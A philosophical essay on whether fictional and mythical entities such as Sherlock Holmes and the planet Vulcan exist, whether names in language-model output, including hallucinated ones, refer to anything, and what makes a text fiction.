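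Raatikainen also asks why a realist shouldn't say that Moloch came into existence later, once Jewish and Christian readers shared the idea of him. It isn't clear how Kripke classifies the name. Rouillé's (2023) lecture slides list "Moloch" with "Gonzago" as an empty fictional name, while Raatikainen reports that Kripke ends up comparing it to "Vulcan".

### The case against

Realists about fictional characters have trouble with the sentence "Sherlock Holmes does not exist", which nearly everyone accepts. *Frivolous Fictions* (Sanson 2016) describes a forced choice between this sentence and claims such as "Doyle created Holmes". Realists keep the claims about Doyle and give up the sentence, while those who explain such talk as pretence do the reverse.

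Kendall Walton and Anthony Everett explain talk about fictional characters as pretence. On their view, someone who calls Mickey Mouse an icon joins an unofficial game of make-believe in which characters exist, and real facts about popular culture make this the right thing to say in the game. This theory requires fewer objects to exist than realism does, but critics doubt that a scholar comparing two characters is pretending anything.

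Stuart Brock objects that realists can't say when or how an author creates a character. Everett asks how many characters there are. In Tolkien's fiction, thousands of dwarves fight in a war against the orcs, but Tolkien didn't create each dwarf in a separate act. Some realists reply that these dwarves aren't individual characters.

Everett also points to stories in which it is unsettled whether two characters are the same person, or in which they both are and aren't. According to Murday's summary in *Fictional Realism and Indeterminate Identity*, Everett argues that realists must then accept unsettled and impossible identities among real things. One possible reply is to separate what is true in a story from how many characters it has. Brock imagines that Doyle meant to reveal that Holmes and Watson were the same man but died before he could write it. Realists can say that there would still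 be two characters, but they then need a rule for counting characters, and they are still looking for one. In *The Identity of Ficta and the Place of Authors*, Paolini Paoletti (2026) argues that facts about authors can help determine which character is which without being part of the character's identity.

Ben Caplan objects that the argument from ordinary talk proves too much. Nathan Salmón once imagined that an armed fanatic had just declared himself emperor of France, and stipulated that "Nappy" would name this emperor if there was one. Salmón says that the name refers to nothing. Yet it seems true that there is an imaginary emperor who Salmón imagined took over France, and none who he imagined took over Canada. If sentences like Van Inwagen's show that characters exist, this one seems to show that Nappy does too.

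### The planet Vulcan

In 1846, observers found the planet Neptune close to where the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had predicted it would be, based on irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1859, he attributed irregularities in Mercury's orbit to unseen matter, perhaps a planet, closer to the sun. Astronomers called the planet Vulcan, and several people thought they had seen it. Enthusiasm later faded, and by 1916 Einstein's general theory of relativity had explained Mercury's motion without an extra planet.

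In a 2014 paper in the proceedings of the European Society for Aesthetics, Zsófia Zvolenszky argues that "Vulcan" doesn't name a merely possible planet either. If the laws of physics had been slightly different and Le Verrier had been right, astronomers would have had a name spelled "Vulcan" for a real planet, but it would have been a different name from ours. She calls the principle that a name that refers to nothing in the actual world refers to nothing in any possible world the inverse-Sinatra principle.

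If Vulcan exists at all, then, it is probably abstract, like Holmes. Kripke didn't mean his theory of characters to apply to Vulcan. But in a later preface, quoted in Tillman and Spencer's *Creature Features* (2024), he admitted that he was "not entirely sure of the difference in principle" between failed scientific posits and the figures of myth, which people had also believed in.

### Three arguments for an abstract Vulcan

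Salmón thinks there is no such difference, and that Vulcan exists if Holmes does. Caplan sets out his argument like this:

1. Authors create fictional characters.
2. If authors create fictional characters, then myth-makers create mythical objects.
3. Therefore myth-makers create mythical objects.

According to *Salmon on Hob and Nob*, Salmón uses "myth" to mean "any mistaken theory that has been held true", so the theory of Vulcan is a myth. On his view, the Loch Ness Monster also exists, but it is an abstract object and not a monster. He argues that mythical objects exist as fictional characters do because people make up both myths and fictions, and the main difference is that they believe the myths and only make believe the fictions. Caplan adds that anyone who accepts fictional characters but rejects mythical objects has to explain why make-believe can bring things into existence when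 belief can't.

In *Empty names, fictional names, mythical names* (2005), Braun reaches the same conclusion by comparing storytellers with theorists. Both use names in sentences, reason about what they are describing, and produce texts that seem to be true or false. Braun argues that if Doyle creates characters by doing these things, Le Verrier creates similar abstract objects by doing them too.

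Tillman and Spencer base a third argument on a recent view that stories are ideas. On this view, an author who creates a story also creates its parts, including its characters. A theory is an idea with parts too, so the creator of a mistaken theory should also have created the objects in it.

All three arguments imply that if Holmes exists, Vulcan does too. A critic of realism can accept this and conclude that neither exists. Tillman and Spencer, who think Holmes exists but Vulcan doesn't, have to show that Holmes's existence doesn't imply Vulcan's.

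### Five productions of the same two lines

They begin with the difference between belief and make-believe. People can make believe whatever they like but can't choose their beliefs the same way. Doyle's make-believe started a game that his readers could join, while Le Verrier was following evidence. The philosopher Jeffrey Goodman points out that Le Verrier intended *not* to create anything.

Tillman and Spencer's reply to Braun uses a two-line story that the writer Sean Hill posted on Twitter. The narrator thinks his therapy is working until he realises that he is the patient, not the doctor, and then that he is only the chair. Tillman and Spencer imagine the same words produced in four other ways.

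| How the lines come about | Intention | Result, according to Tillman and Spencer |
|---|---|---|
| By accident | None | Not really a text |
| An artist who knows only Japanese draws them | To make attractive shapes | No names and nothing true or false, though perhaps a text of some sort |
| A linguistics professor who doesn't understand English writes them | To give a class an example of English | A text but no story |
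| A liar tells them | To make people believe them | A story, loosely speaking, but no character |
| Hill posts them | To write fiction with a main character | A story and a character |

The professor's example meets every condition on Braun's list but produces no character, so the conditions are not enough to create one. Braun could reply that he was talking only about storytelling and theorising. The example of the lie addresses this reply because lying is a kind of storytelling. Tillman and Spencer conclude that the liar, like Le Verrier, lacks an intention to create a character.

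The lie is a poor test, though, because its "I" refers to the liar, who already exists, so the lie doesn't invent anyone. A better test is the student who makes up the historian Dorothea Wexcombe and her book to deceive his examiner. He wants his reader to believe in something that doesn't exist, as Le Verrier did, but he invents a person deliberately, as Doyle did. It is hard to say whether this counts as intending to create a character, and the five cases don't help to decide.

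### Characters that nobody meant to create

The intention to create a character can't be essential, because authors can apparently produce characters without it. Tillman and Spencer discuss three cases:

- Braun suggests that Doyle may have started writing about Holmes before he had any clear intention to create a character.
- Brock imagines an author who believes that there are no fictional characters and openly intends not to create any.
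- Zvolenszky imagines that Tolstoy wrongly took Andrei Bolkonsky, a character in *War and Peace*, for a historical figure like Napoleon, and meant to write about the real man.

Tillman and Spencer accept that each author would produce a character without meaning to, much as a walker leaves footprints. The Tolstoy in Zvolenszky's example then looks very much like Le Verrier, since both thought they were writing about something real. If Tolstoy could produce Bolkonsky by mistake, perhaps Le Verrier produced Vulcan the same way.

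Tillman and Spencer answer that the two men were taking part in different practices. A carpenter who believes there are no tables, only particles arranged in the shape of tables, still makes tables, because he works in a craft that other people established to make them. Similarly, generations of authors have meant to create characters, so someone who tells a story in the usual way creates them whatever he thinks he is doing. The practice of explaining the world aims to describe what already exists, not to create things, and a theorist who fails produces a false description.

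This is better than the argument from belief and make-believe, because it explains the imagined Tolstoy's case as well as Doyle's. But Tillman and Spencer admit that they aren't sure how social practices work, and some practices are mixed. The Norse myths about Thor, for example, both entertained people and explained thunder. Tillman and Spencer judge that explanation was central enough to these myths that their Thor doesn't exist, but that Sisyphus does, because his myth mainly teaches a moral lesson. It seems odd for a mythical figure's existence to depend on how much the myth was meant to explain. Salis (2013), in *Fictional Entities*, avoids dividing myths this way by treating mythical characters as a separate group from both fictional characters and the posits of false theories.

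The Thor of Marvel comics raises a related difficulty because he seems to be the old god in a new story. If there was no mythical Thor, Stan Lee and Jack Kirby can't have borrowed him. Tillman and Spencer say that if Lee and Kirby meant to borrow him, they unknowingly created a new character, as the imagined Tolstoy did.

Goodman has another argument against an abstract Vulcan. If theorising produces abstract objects, Le Verrier's successful work on Neptune should have produced an abstract Neptune in addition to the planet. Tillman and Spencer find this incredible. Their opponents could reply that theorising produces an abstract object only when there is no real one. Whether an abstract object exists would then depend on what is in the sky, which may seem strange, but Tillman and Spencer accept something similar about *War and Peace*. They think that Tolstoy wrote about the real Napoleon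 without creating a second one, and that in Zvolenszky's case he would have produced Bolkonsky only because there was no real Bolkonsky. This makes the Neptune argument weaker than it looks.

Tillman and Spencer also have to reject some of the ordinary talk that supports realism. A historian might say that astronomers hypothesised that Vulcan, but not Glibglam, was a planet. This seems to be true and to be about Vulcan. Tillman and Spencer are willing to deny such statements, but then a critic can likewise deny that Doyle created Holmes. They separately argue for the reality of characters on the grounds that courts decide who owns them and who gets credit for creating them. This is some evidence that society treats characters as real things, though a critic could say that the law really protects authors' work.

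### Can a language model produce a character?

Tillman and Spencer mention language models in a footnote about the lawsuit that the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, filed against OpenAI in September 2023. They tentatively suggest that models can produce fictional characters, but only by engaging in the right way with the established practice of storytelling. Models may therefore depend on the earlier creative work of human authors.

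The suggestion fits their theory, since they think a practice can produce a character without anyone intending to create one. But the imagined Tolstoy and Brock's sceptical author both intended to write fiction. If a model has no intentions at all, it may be closer to the accident that produces no text. Tillman and Spencer don't say what a model would have to do to engage "in the right way", which depends partly on what makes a text fiction.

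### What this means for the invented historian

If a model's short story about a lonely archivist does count as fiction, both kinds of realist can say that Dorothea Wexcombe exists as a fictional character. She is like Hamlet rather than Gonzago, because within the story she is a real historian whose work the archivist reads. She would be like Gonzago if she were instead a character in a novel the archivist reads.

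The realists disagree about the answer a model gives an essay writer. A request for facts belongs to the practice of describing the world, so Tillman and Spencer's view implies that the answer creates no Wexcombe of any kind, only a text and perhaps an idea of a historian.

On Salmón's view, a mythical historian exists as soon as someone believes the answer. If models don't have beliefs, the mythical historian comes to exist when the essay writer believes the answer, not when the model writes it. Similarly, someone can list an invented name from Jung and Gonen's test, such as the Battle for Wagner, without believing that there was such a battle, so the list alone doesn't create a mythical battle.

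A mythical historian is an abstract object, so she never studied Lübeck or wrote a book. Salmón thinks believers who use a mythical name typically refer to the mythical object. If the name in the model's answer also refers to it, the sentence about salt and walls is false rather than without a truth value. Braun would probably disagree, because he thinks Le Verrier created an abstract object but did not refer to it when he used the name "Vulcan". On his view, the name in the model's answer could be empty even if the object exists.

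The historian who misreads a shelf mark as an author's name makes the same kind of mistake as the translators in Eissfeldt's theory. Kripke's treatment of Moloch suggests that her misreading doesn't even create a legendary scholar. On Salmón's view it does, because she believes her mistaken theory. Raatikainen's question also applies here. If other scholars copied the footnote and argued about Wexcombe for fifty years, it would be harder to deny that they shared a legend.

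Realism doesn't help a lawyer who cites *Vlad v Romania*. Precedents, like nations, are products of human activity, but making one up isn't enough to create it. A court has to decide the case, and no court decided this one. At most it is a mythical precedent, and a mythical precedent is not a precedent, just as the Loch Ness Monster is not a monster.

A failed posit can also become a character. Tillman and Spencer suggest that Harl Vincent may have turned Le Verrier's idea into a fictional character in his 1932 science-fiction story "Vulcan's Workshop". Similarly, a novelist could come across Dorothea Wexcombe in a student's bibliography and write a book about her. For Tillman and Spencer, she would begin to exist with the novel, whereas Salmón could say that the novelist had borrowed someone who already existed.

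## Whether names in a model's output refer to anything

A lawyer who asks a model for cases that follow *Pilecki v Poland* might get a list containing the real *Horbacz v Poland* and the invented *Jeziorski v Poland*. The natural description, that the first name refers to a case and the second doesn't, assumes that names in a model's output can refer at all. If they can't, neither name on that list refers to anything, and failure to refer doesn't distinguish fabricated names from the others.

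Stone and Stojnić (2026) make a similar point about hallucination in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They argue that anyone who faults a chatbot for inventing a source implicitly accepts that its better answers could refer to real sources. A sceptic can reply that the lawyer, rather than the list, supplies the reference by reading both entries as names of cases, and that this reading picks out a case for only one of them.

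Most of the debate is about whether a model's words refer, not whether the model itself does. These can differ. If a student mistakes a man at a party for the philosopher Aston-Martin and uses that name to talk about him, Kripke would say that the student refers to the man, while the name still refers to the philosopher.

### Can text alone connect a name to a thing?

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" could be produced. Ants crawling through sand might happen to trace the words, or a logic student called Luke might write them in a text message. The ants' trail isn't wrong about anyone, but Luke is wrong about Peano, because Gödel proved this. To be wrong about Peano, Luke must have referred to him.

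Sceptics think a model's output is like the ants' trail. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land (retold in Koch 2025, *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*). Even if the octopus learned to imitate perfectly how people use the word "coconut", it could not connect the word to coconuts, because it has never been on land. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position, because it has only the forms of words, and form doesn't determine what a word stands for.

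Mandelkern and Linzen reply that Luke is hardly better off than a model. Suppose all he has read about Peano is one sentence that wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof. Luke couldn't tell the two men apart, and his only substantive belief about "Peano" is true of Gödel. His use of the name still refers to Peano because of the name's history, as Kripke's account holds. Similarly, most people can't tell an elm from a beech, but someone who points at an elm and calls it a beech has said something false. A model's training text also consists of words with histories, and those histories may be enough for its output to refer, even if the model has no access to them.

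This is a good answer to the argument from form, but it doesn't prove that models' words refer. Luke belongs to a community of speakers whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano himself, but a model may not belong to that community. Membership might require an intention to use words as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen say this intention can't be a conscious thought about one's speech community, since children refer to things without having such thoughts. They leave open whether models have a simpler, implicit intention.

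They also describe Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. Most people would probably accept that Izzy's messages can refer to Peano, which suggests that isolation from the world does not prevent reference. The example is less useful for questions about intentions, because Izzy is a person and presumably has them.

If words inherit reference through their history, the natural description of the lawyer's list is correct. On that view, "Horbacz v Poland" refers to a court's decision because the name's history leads back to it, while "Jeziorski v Poland" has no such history and so refers to nothing.

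### What keeps a name attached to its bearer?

Kripke thought that a person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the speaker she learned it from. Koch assumes that models have no intentions, and argues that their design does the same job:

1. A name refers to a thing if its use goes back, through a chain of users, to an occasion when someone gave the thing that name.
2. Something has to preserve the reference at each link. In people it is an intention, because people are free to give an old name to something new.
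3. Developers build models to use words as the training text uses them, and a model isn't free to decide otherwise.
4. A model therefore preserves the reference of names in its training text.

Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects to the third step, arguing that models process words as statistical patterns, which is not obviously how people do it, and that they can't see the red beach ball a person describes. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that the step concerns what developers built models to do, not how models do it. He adds that on Kripke's view speakers needn't be able to recognise what they refer to. Both of Koch's replies seem right.

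Green's other objection is harder to answer. Koch holds that once a speaker has learned a name, she can refer with it as long as she does not intend to use it differently. Green imagines a woman who uses Barack Obama's name and says that she did not intend to refer to anyone. The woman meets Koch's condition, but we would doubt that she had referred to Obama.

Even if Koch is right, his argument applies only to names in the training text. The design that lets a model copy "Horbacz" also lets it compose "Jeziorski", and a composed name has no earlier reference to preserve. The same is true of the name of the invented historian Dorothea Wexcombe, if it appears nowhere in the training text.

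Instead of chains, Green's alternative uses what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Green can say "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "the dog barks", without knowing what it means, and the words still have their usual meaning. Dust that settles into the same shapes has no meaning. Since models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that their words have their usual meanings and their names refer.

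Koch replies that a phatic act requires an intention. A cough that sounds like "go" isn't the word "go", even from a fluent speaker. His other reply matters more for fabrication. Suppose he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" at random, and somebody he has never heard of happens to be called that. He clearly hasn't referred to this person, although his grammar is faultless. Green could answer that a made-up name has no usual reference for a phatic act to carry. But then something besides grammar, such as the name's history, must determine which names have a usual reference.

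Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that models join chains. He thinks models use online posts only as data about which words follow which, just as a researcher could count the "and"s in philosophy books while ignoring what Kant meant. On his view, output has meaning because the designers built the system to give true answers. He compares it to a thermostat, which has no intentions but can display a true temperature because that is its purpose. He holds that a duplicate of ChatGPT that formed by accident, without designers or training on human posts, would produce no truths. He also thinks a model treats names more or less as descriptions, as in Searle's cluster theory.

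Wheeler's counting comparison understates what training does. A count of "and" needn't depend on the subject of a book, but what a model learns to write after "Peano" depends on what people wrote about Peano, and so indirectly on Peano himself. Wheeler also cites ChatGPT's own explanations of how it works, on the grounds that they repeat public documentation. Even an accurate description of the mechanism wouldn't settle whether it preserves reference.

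The appeal to designers also has difficulties. Wheeler points out that a bank's automatic e-mails to "Samuel" can refer to Wheeler himself or to his son, who has the same name, though nobody at the bank is thinking of either man. But as Stone and Stojnić note, designers decide what a form letter will say, and nobody decides what ChatGPT will answer. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine two teams that build the same model, one to measure the probability of sentences and the other to serve as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text.

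Still, Wheeler's account explains well how a fabricated name can fail. A thermostat that shows 70 degrees in a freezing room hasn't done what its designers built it to do. Likewise, a chatbot's designers want the cases it lists to be real, and *Jeziorski v Poland* doesn't serve that purpose. This counts as a failure even if nobody believes or intends anything about *Jeziorski* in particular.

### A new name for Robespierre

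Lederman and Mahowald examine the idea that models are like libraries or printing presses, which pass on what people have written but have no beliefs or intentions. If so, a model's words can have only derivative meaning. For example, "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page of a biography refers to the poet because the copy derives from what the biographer wrote. The name would still refer to him if the page had fallen into the photocopier by accident.

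New sentences are harder to account for because there is no original to copy. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces the name in a sentence with another name from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, because the words come from human text and the structure comes from the original sentence. A program that draws single words at random could produce a sentence only by chance, and they judge that the sentence as a whole would mean nothing. They think language models are more like the first program, because a model trained on intelligible text reliably produces intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish.

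This explains how a fabrication can be about a real person. If a model credits the EFF's Corynne McSherry with an article she never wrote, her name still derives from text about her. Lederman and Mahowald found that some new names apparently refer too, even though they have no such source.

GPT-4 was asked to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and give facts about them without revealing who it was. The model described "Marion Starlight", an eighteenth-century figure who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, became increasingly paranoid, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses.

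In their other example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it and uses those names to describe it, so even the things named are new. Lederman and Mahowald didn't test this, but expected models to be able to do it.

If models have no intentions, the reference of these names has to come from people. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities and find a problem with each:

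- It could come from the people who rated the model's answers during training, but models without such training would probably do well enough at the task too.
- It could come from the model's creators, but that raises the problem of the two teams.
- The user may have intended the new name to stand for whoever fits the description. But a random text generator could produce the same prompt by chance, and the name would still seem to refer.
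- It could come from the reader. They find this the most promising answer, but a reader would understand letters that the wind had blown into the sand equally well, and those mean nothing.

One could also deny that the new names refer. The remaining option is that the model has intentions. According to interpretationism, the view behind Dennett's intentional stance, a system really has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. The hypothesis that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre is simple, and it predicts how the model would answer further questions about Starlight. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should treat such cases as evidence that models have intentions.

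The example is ambiguous because most of the description also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day. An intention could settle which man the name stands for, but the text doesn't show that the model had chosen either before it began. Researchers could check by resuming the conversation many times from the same point and asking who Starlight is. If almost every answer were Robespierre, that would support the hypothesis about intention. If a fair number were Saint-Just, the name may not have had a definite referent.

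Stone and Stojnić think the intention doesn't matter. They imagine a friend who plays the same game and means to describe another revolutionary, Paul Barras, but misremembers the facts and gives the same description as GPT-4. They say the friend's text is still about Robespierre. This isn't obvious, since Donnellan would probably say that the friend's "Marion Starlight" refers to Barras, the man the friend had in mind. Fitting the description also can't be enough by itself, because Kripke's coincidental detective fits the Holmes stories perfectly and they aren't about him.

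Stone and Stojnić could give a better explanation, because they also hold that what a new name refers to depends partly on the real situation that caused someone to introduce it. The friend's garbled facts about Barras presumably came from accounts of Robespierre, and so did GPT-4's description of Starlight. The description of Wexcombe doesn't come from accounts of any one historian, so although both names are new, only "Marion Starlight" can be traced to a real person.

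### Do meaningful words need someone who means them?

Stone and Stojnić set out the wider problem as three claims that can't all be true:

1. Chatbots' output is meaningful.
2. Output is meaningful only if it comes from something with intentions to communicate.
3. Chatbots have no such intentions.

Sceptics reject the first claim. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third and treat ChatGPT as a full cognitive agent. Stone and Stojnić reject the second because of how slips of the tongue work. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the cat family, but says "rats" instead, has said something false about rats. A doctor who accidentally sends a nurse a message meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", has sent the nurse a meaningful instruction. Stone and Stojnić think that which word someone produces depends on which item the brain's language system selected and on that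 item's history, and that models also select items with the right kind of history. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, likewise recommends judging models by theories of what gives language its content, rather than theories of what gives mental states theirs.

The evidence from slips doesn't fully support this conclusion. It shows that a particular word can be meaningful without a matching intention, but the speakers in these examples usually mean what they say, and a system that never had any intentions might be different. Stone and Stojnić compare chatbots to a chess program, whose moves are real moves even though it doesn't intentionally follow the rules. The comparison is persuasive for words that already have a conventional meaning, but less helpful for new names, since no convention yet determines what they stand for.

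Stone and Stojnić's theory does help with names that are nearly right, such as "Zac Goldwin" in the summary of the article about Zac Goldsmith. They allow that a misspelled word can still be the same word if it comes from the right item. If the model selected "Goldsmith" and garbled the ending, "Goldwin" refers to Goldsmith and not to an invented politician. If it built the surname from unrelated pieces, "Goldwin" may be a new name. The summary looks the same either way, so someone would have to examine how the model produced the name to tell which happened.

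### Names with too many sources

A fabricated name can also trace back to several people rather than one. If a model invents a citation that combines one researcher's first name, another's surname and the findings of a third, each part comes from a different real person.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) argues that reference depends on a "referential profile", a structured set of descriptions, contrasts, inferences and corrections that people use to keep track of what they are talking about, rather than on a single link between a word and a thing. For example, people use one profile when "Paris" means the French capital and another when it means the town in Texas. On this view, training gives a model numerical versions of these profiles, and the context determines which of them becomes active. Hallucination often comes from activating or recombining the wrong profiles, rather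 than from lacking them.

Some of Rhee's evidence comes from Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model wrote about the bridge in many different contexts. This supports the claim that models have profiles that affect what they write, but it doesn't show that every profile corresponds to something real, since a model could have an equally rich profile for Sherlock Holmes.

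Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may learn from many speech communities at once, and that this could make it indeterminate what its words refer to. An invented expert called "Sarah Chen" is an extreme case, because the training text probably mentions many real women with that name. It would be strange to say that the name refers partly to each of them, or to whichever one appears most often in that text.

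Lederman and Mahowald's test for derived structure is whether the output would have been different if the training text had been different. A similar test could work for names. GPT-4 would hardly have written that description of Marion Starlight without the accounts of Robespierre. But a model could still have produced the same invented expert named Sarah Chen if any one real Sarah Chen had never appeared in print, because both parts of the name are common. This is a good reason to say that the name refers to none of the real Sarah Chens. The test is rough, and its result is unclear if two people contributed equally to a blend.

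### Which accounts separate a fabricated name from a fictional one?

The history of an established name often shows whether it came from fiction. A model that writes "Sherlock Holmes" continues a practice that began with Conan Doyle's stories, while a model that repeats "Sarah Chen" from News-USA Today continues one that began with a bogus quotation. Both histories end in what Donnellan called a block, but only the first begins in fiction. Mandelkern and Linzen's approach and Koch's can therefore distinguish the two names if they take account of how each began. On Rhee's account, the model itself might distinguish them, because a profile of Holmes would include Doyle and the stories, while a profile of the invented Chen would probably resemble that of a real expert.

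New names are a harder case. "Dorothea Wexcombe" has no earlier history in either the model's short story or its answer to the essay writer. The model can assemble the name from the same pieces in both, and the grammar is the same. Koch's chains, Green's phatic acts and the comparison with a library therefore give no reason to treat the two uses differently. Sceptics can't distinguish them by reference either, since they think even real names in a model's output refer to nothing.

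Wheeler's account can distinguish hallucinated names from fictional ones by purpose if it allows models more than one purpose. He says that designers built ChatGPT to answer queries with true sentences, which would make every requested story a malfunction. But developers also want their models to write stories. If that counts as a purpose too, inventing a historian is a malfunction in a factual answer but not in a story. It remains unclear which purpose applies when a prompt could be asking for either.

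An interpretationist would look at the model's behaviour. A model might mention a nonexistent book, *The Toll-Keepers of Lübeck*, once in a story and once in a factual answer. If a user then asks where to buy it, and the model says after the story that it made the book up but suggests a bookshop after the factual answer, this is some evidence that it was inventing in the first case and mistaken in the second. The evidence would be weaker if the model withdrew the title as soon as the user asked about the factual answer, because it might have given up a belief or never had one.

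Stone and Stojnić would look for the difference in the conventions of language, which they think govern how a new name enters a conversation. If the rules for starting a story differ from those for reporting a fact, the same name could enter in two different ways, regardless of any intentions the model may have.

Fictional realists can draw a comparison with the keyboard picture, where the model makes a shape and then uses a new name to refer to it. They could say that a model that writes a story similarly makes a character, and that someone who later discusses "Wexcombe" can refer to that character. But this works only if the model's text is fiction, and we can't establish that by showing that its names refer.

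## What makes a text fiction, and whether a model's output can qualify

Some philosophers hold that a text is fiction because of what its author was doing, and others that it is fiction because of how readers use it. The disagreement rarely matters for a novel, because its author meant it as fiction and its readers take it that way. A short story by a language model has readers, but perhaps nobody who meant its sentences as fiction.

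On all the main theories, being made up isn't enough to make a text fiction. In *Fiction as a Genre*, Friend discusses James Frey's *A Million Little Pieces*, which was published as a memoir of drug abuse. Readers were outraged to learn that Frey had invented parts of it, though they wouldn't have minded the same inventions in a novel. Friend concludes that deception doesn't turn non-fiction into fiction. By the same reasoning, the fact that no court ever decided the invented precedent *Vlad v Romania* doesn't make it fiction.

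### Pretending to assert

Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, compares a report in the New York Times with the opening of Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green*, in which a Lieutenant Andrew Chase-White potters in a Dublin garden in April 1916. The reporter makes assertions, so she is committed to their truth, to believing them, and to being able to offer evidence for them. Murdoch takes on none of these commitments, so she hasn't made a mistake if Lieutenant Chase-White never existed.

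On Searle's account, Murdoch is pretending to make assertions, without trying to fool anyone. She actually writes the sentences, just as a child pretending to drive a parked car actually turns the wheel. Writers and readers share conventions that suspend the usual commitments of assertion without changing what the words mean. A liar doesn't need these conventions, because he just breaks the rule that speakers must believe what they assert.

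Searle holds that writing fiction involves pretending to make assertions, which nobody can do without intending to. He therefore concludes that the author's intentions determine whether a text is fiction, and that "no textual property, syntactical or semantic" can identify it as such. On this view, a text can't be fiction without an author who has intentions.

A novel can also contain real assertions. Searle thinks Tolstoy meant the remark about happy and unhappy families at the start of *Anna Karenina* sincerely. Searle tests what an author is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. If Sherlock Holmes went from Baker Street to Paddington Station by an impossible route, Conan Doyle would have made a mistake, but inventing Dr Watson was not one. The test also works for a bedtime story that teaches children about volcanoes, where a wrong temperature for lava would be a mistake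 but a talking goat would not.

### Inviting readers to imagine

In *Standing in the last ditch*, Currie (2014) wants a theory of what storytellers do, beyond the fact that they aren't asserting what they say. He thinks they offer readers something to imagine and intend readers to recognise this. He compares fiction to pictures. People see faces in clouds and paintings, but only the paintings depict faces, because only painters intend people to see them. Similarly, someone might use the Bible, *Middlemarch* or marks on an eroded rock as a guide to imagining, but of these only *Middlemarch* is fiction.

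Searle rejected the idea that storytelling is a speech act of its own. He argued that the meaning of a sentence determines which act a speaker performs with it, so if storytelling were a separate act, every word would need a second, fictional meaning. This objection is weak, because "The ice is thin" can be a remark or a warning without changing its meaning, and it could presumably be an invitation to imagine as well.

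Friend's better objection is that non-fiction invites imagining too. Anyone who reads Ernest Shackleton's account of his Antarctic expedition without imagining the ordeal has missed something. In his original 1990 definition, Currie dealt with this by adding that a work of fiction can be true only by accident. But the Roman historian Tacitus was still writing history when he made up speeches and described a general's dream, though he didn't expect readers to believe every word.

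In his later, much more modest theory, Currie claims only that two works resulting from exactly the same communicative intentions are fiction or non-fiction to the same degree. He admits that even this version faces problems, and that if they are serious, the prospects for a theory based on intentions are poor.

Stock (2017) also uses intentions to explain what is true within a story. Her "extreme intentionalism" is, roughly, the view that a story's content is exactly what its author intended readers to imagine.

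### Lewis on what is true in a story

The philosopher David Lewis gave a different account in *Truth in Fiction* (1978), using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. He considers the worlds where somebody tells the story as known fact. A statement is true in the story if at least one of these worlds where it is true is more like the actual world than any of them where it is false.

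In one story, Sherlock Holmes concludes that a snake reached its victim by climbing a bell rope. A zoologist later pointed out that snakes of that species can't climb ropes. The story never quite says that Holmes was right, so in the worlds that fit the story and are most like ours, he got it wrong. To avoid this result, Lewis offered a second version, which replaces the actual world with what people in the author's community openly believed. Doyle's readers had no shared belief that ruled out a rope-climbing snake, so in the story Holmes solved the case.

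This is a way to specify a story's reference world, including facts the story leaves out. In *Fiction-Making as a Gricean Illocutionary Type*, García-Carpintero tests theories of fiction by how they explain such unstated facts, and criticises the explanations given by Lewis, Currie and Walton.

Lewis identifies a story with a particular act of telling. If two people independently wrote the same words, they would have told two stories, and words that nobody told would not be fiction. It is also unclear whose beliefs fill in what a model's story leaves unstated. They could be those of the user's community or those common in the training text.

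### A story in the cracks of a rock

Kendall Walton thinks a text can be fiction without an author. On his theory, a work of fiction is a prop in a game of make-believe, like a doll or a toy truck, and it is fiction because it functions as one. He imagines two rocks whose natural cracks form English words. The cracks on one rock spell out that Mount Merapi is erupting, but they give us no reason to believe it if we know that nobody made them. The cracks on the other spell out the start of a story about three bears, which we can enjoy much as we would if someone had written it.

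Currie replied that the second rock is only "pseudofiction", something people can treat as if it were fiction. Stock says that such marks are not fiction and make nothing true in a story, although people can use them to prompt their imagination. *Editors' Introduction* (Kiernan and Anscomb, 2021) presents an article by Guillaume Schuppert, who objects that Currie's reply is circular because it assumes that there is no fiction without an author. Schuppert adds that the rock gives us a reason to imagine three bears rather than three little pigs, which is hard to explain with theories based on intention. But the ordinary meaning of "bears" seems to explain this well enough, as long as someone has decided to read the cracks as a story.

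The dispute is partly about what the word "fiction" means. Friend points out that Walton's subject is representations that guide imagining, a wider class than fiction in the ordinary sense. Both sides agree that a text without an author can do for its readers much of what a story does.

Schuppert also mentions a real case closer to a language model. The French writer Raymond Queneau published ten sonnets whose lines readers can recombine, which gives 10¹⁴ possible poems. Queneau can't have read more than a tiny fraction of them, so either he is the author of poems he never read, or most of the poems have no author.

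### Fiction as a genre

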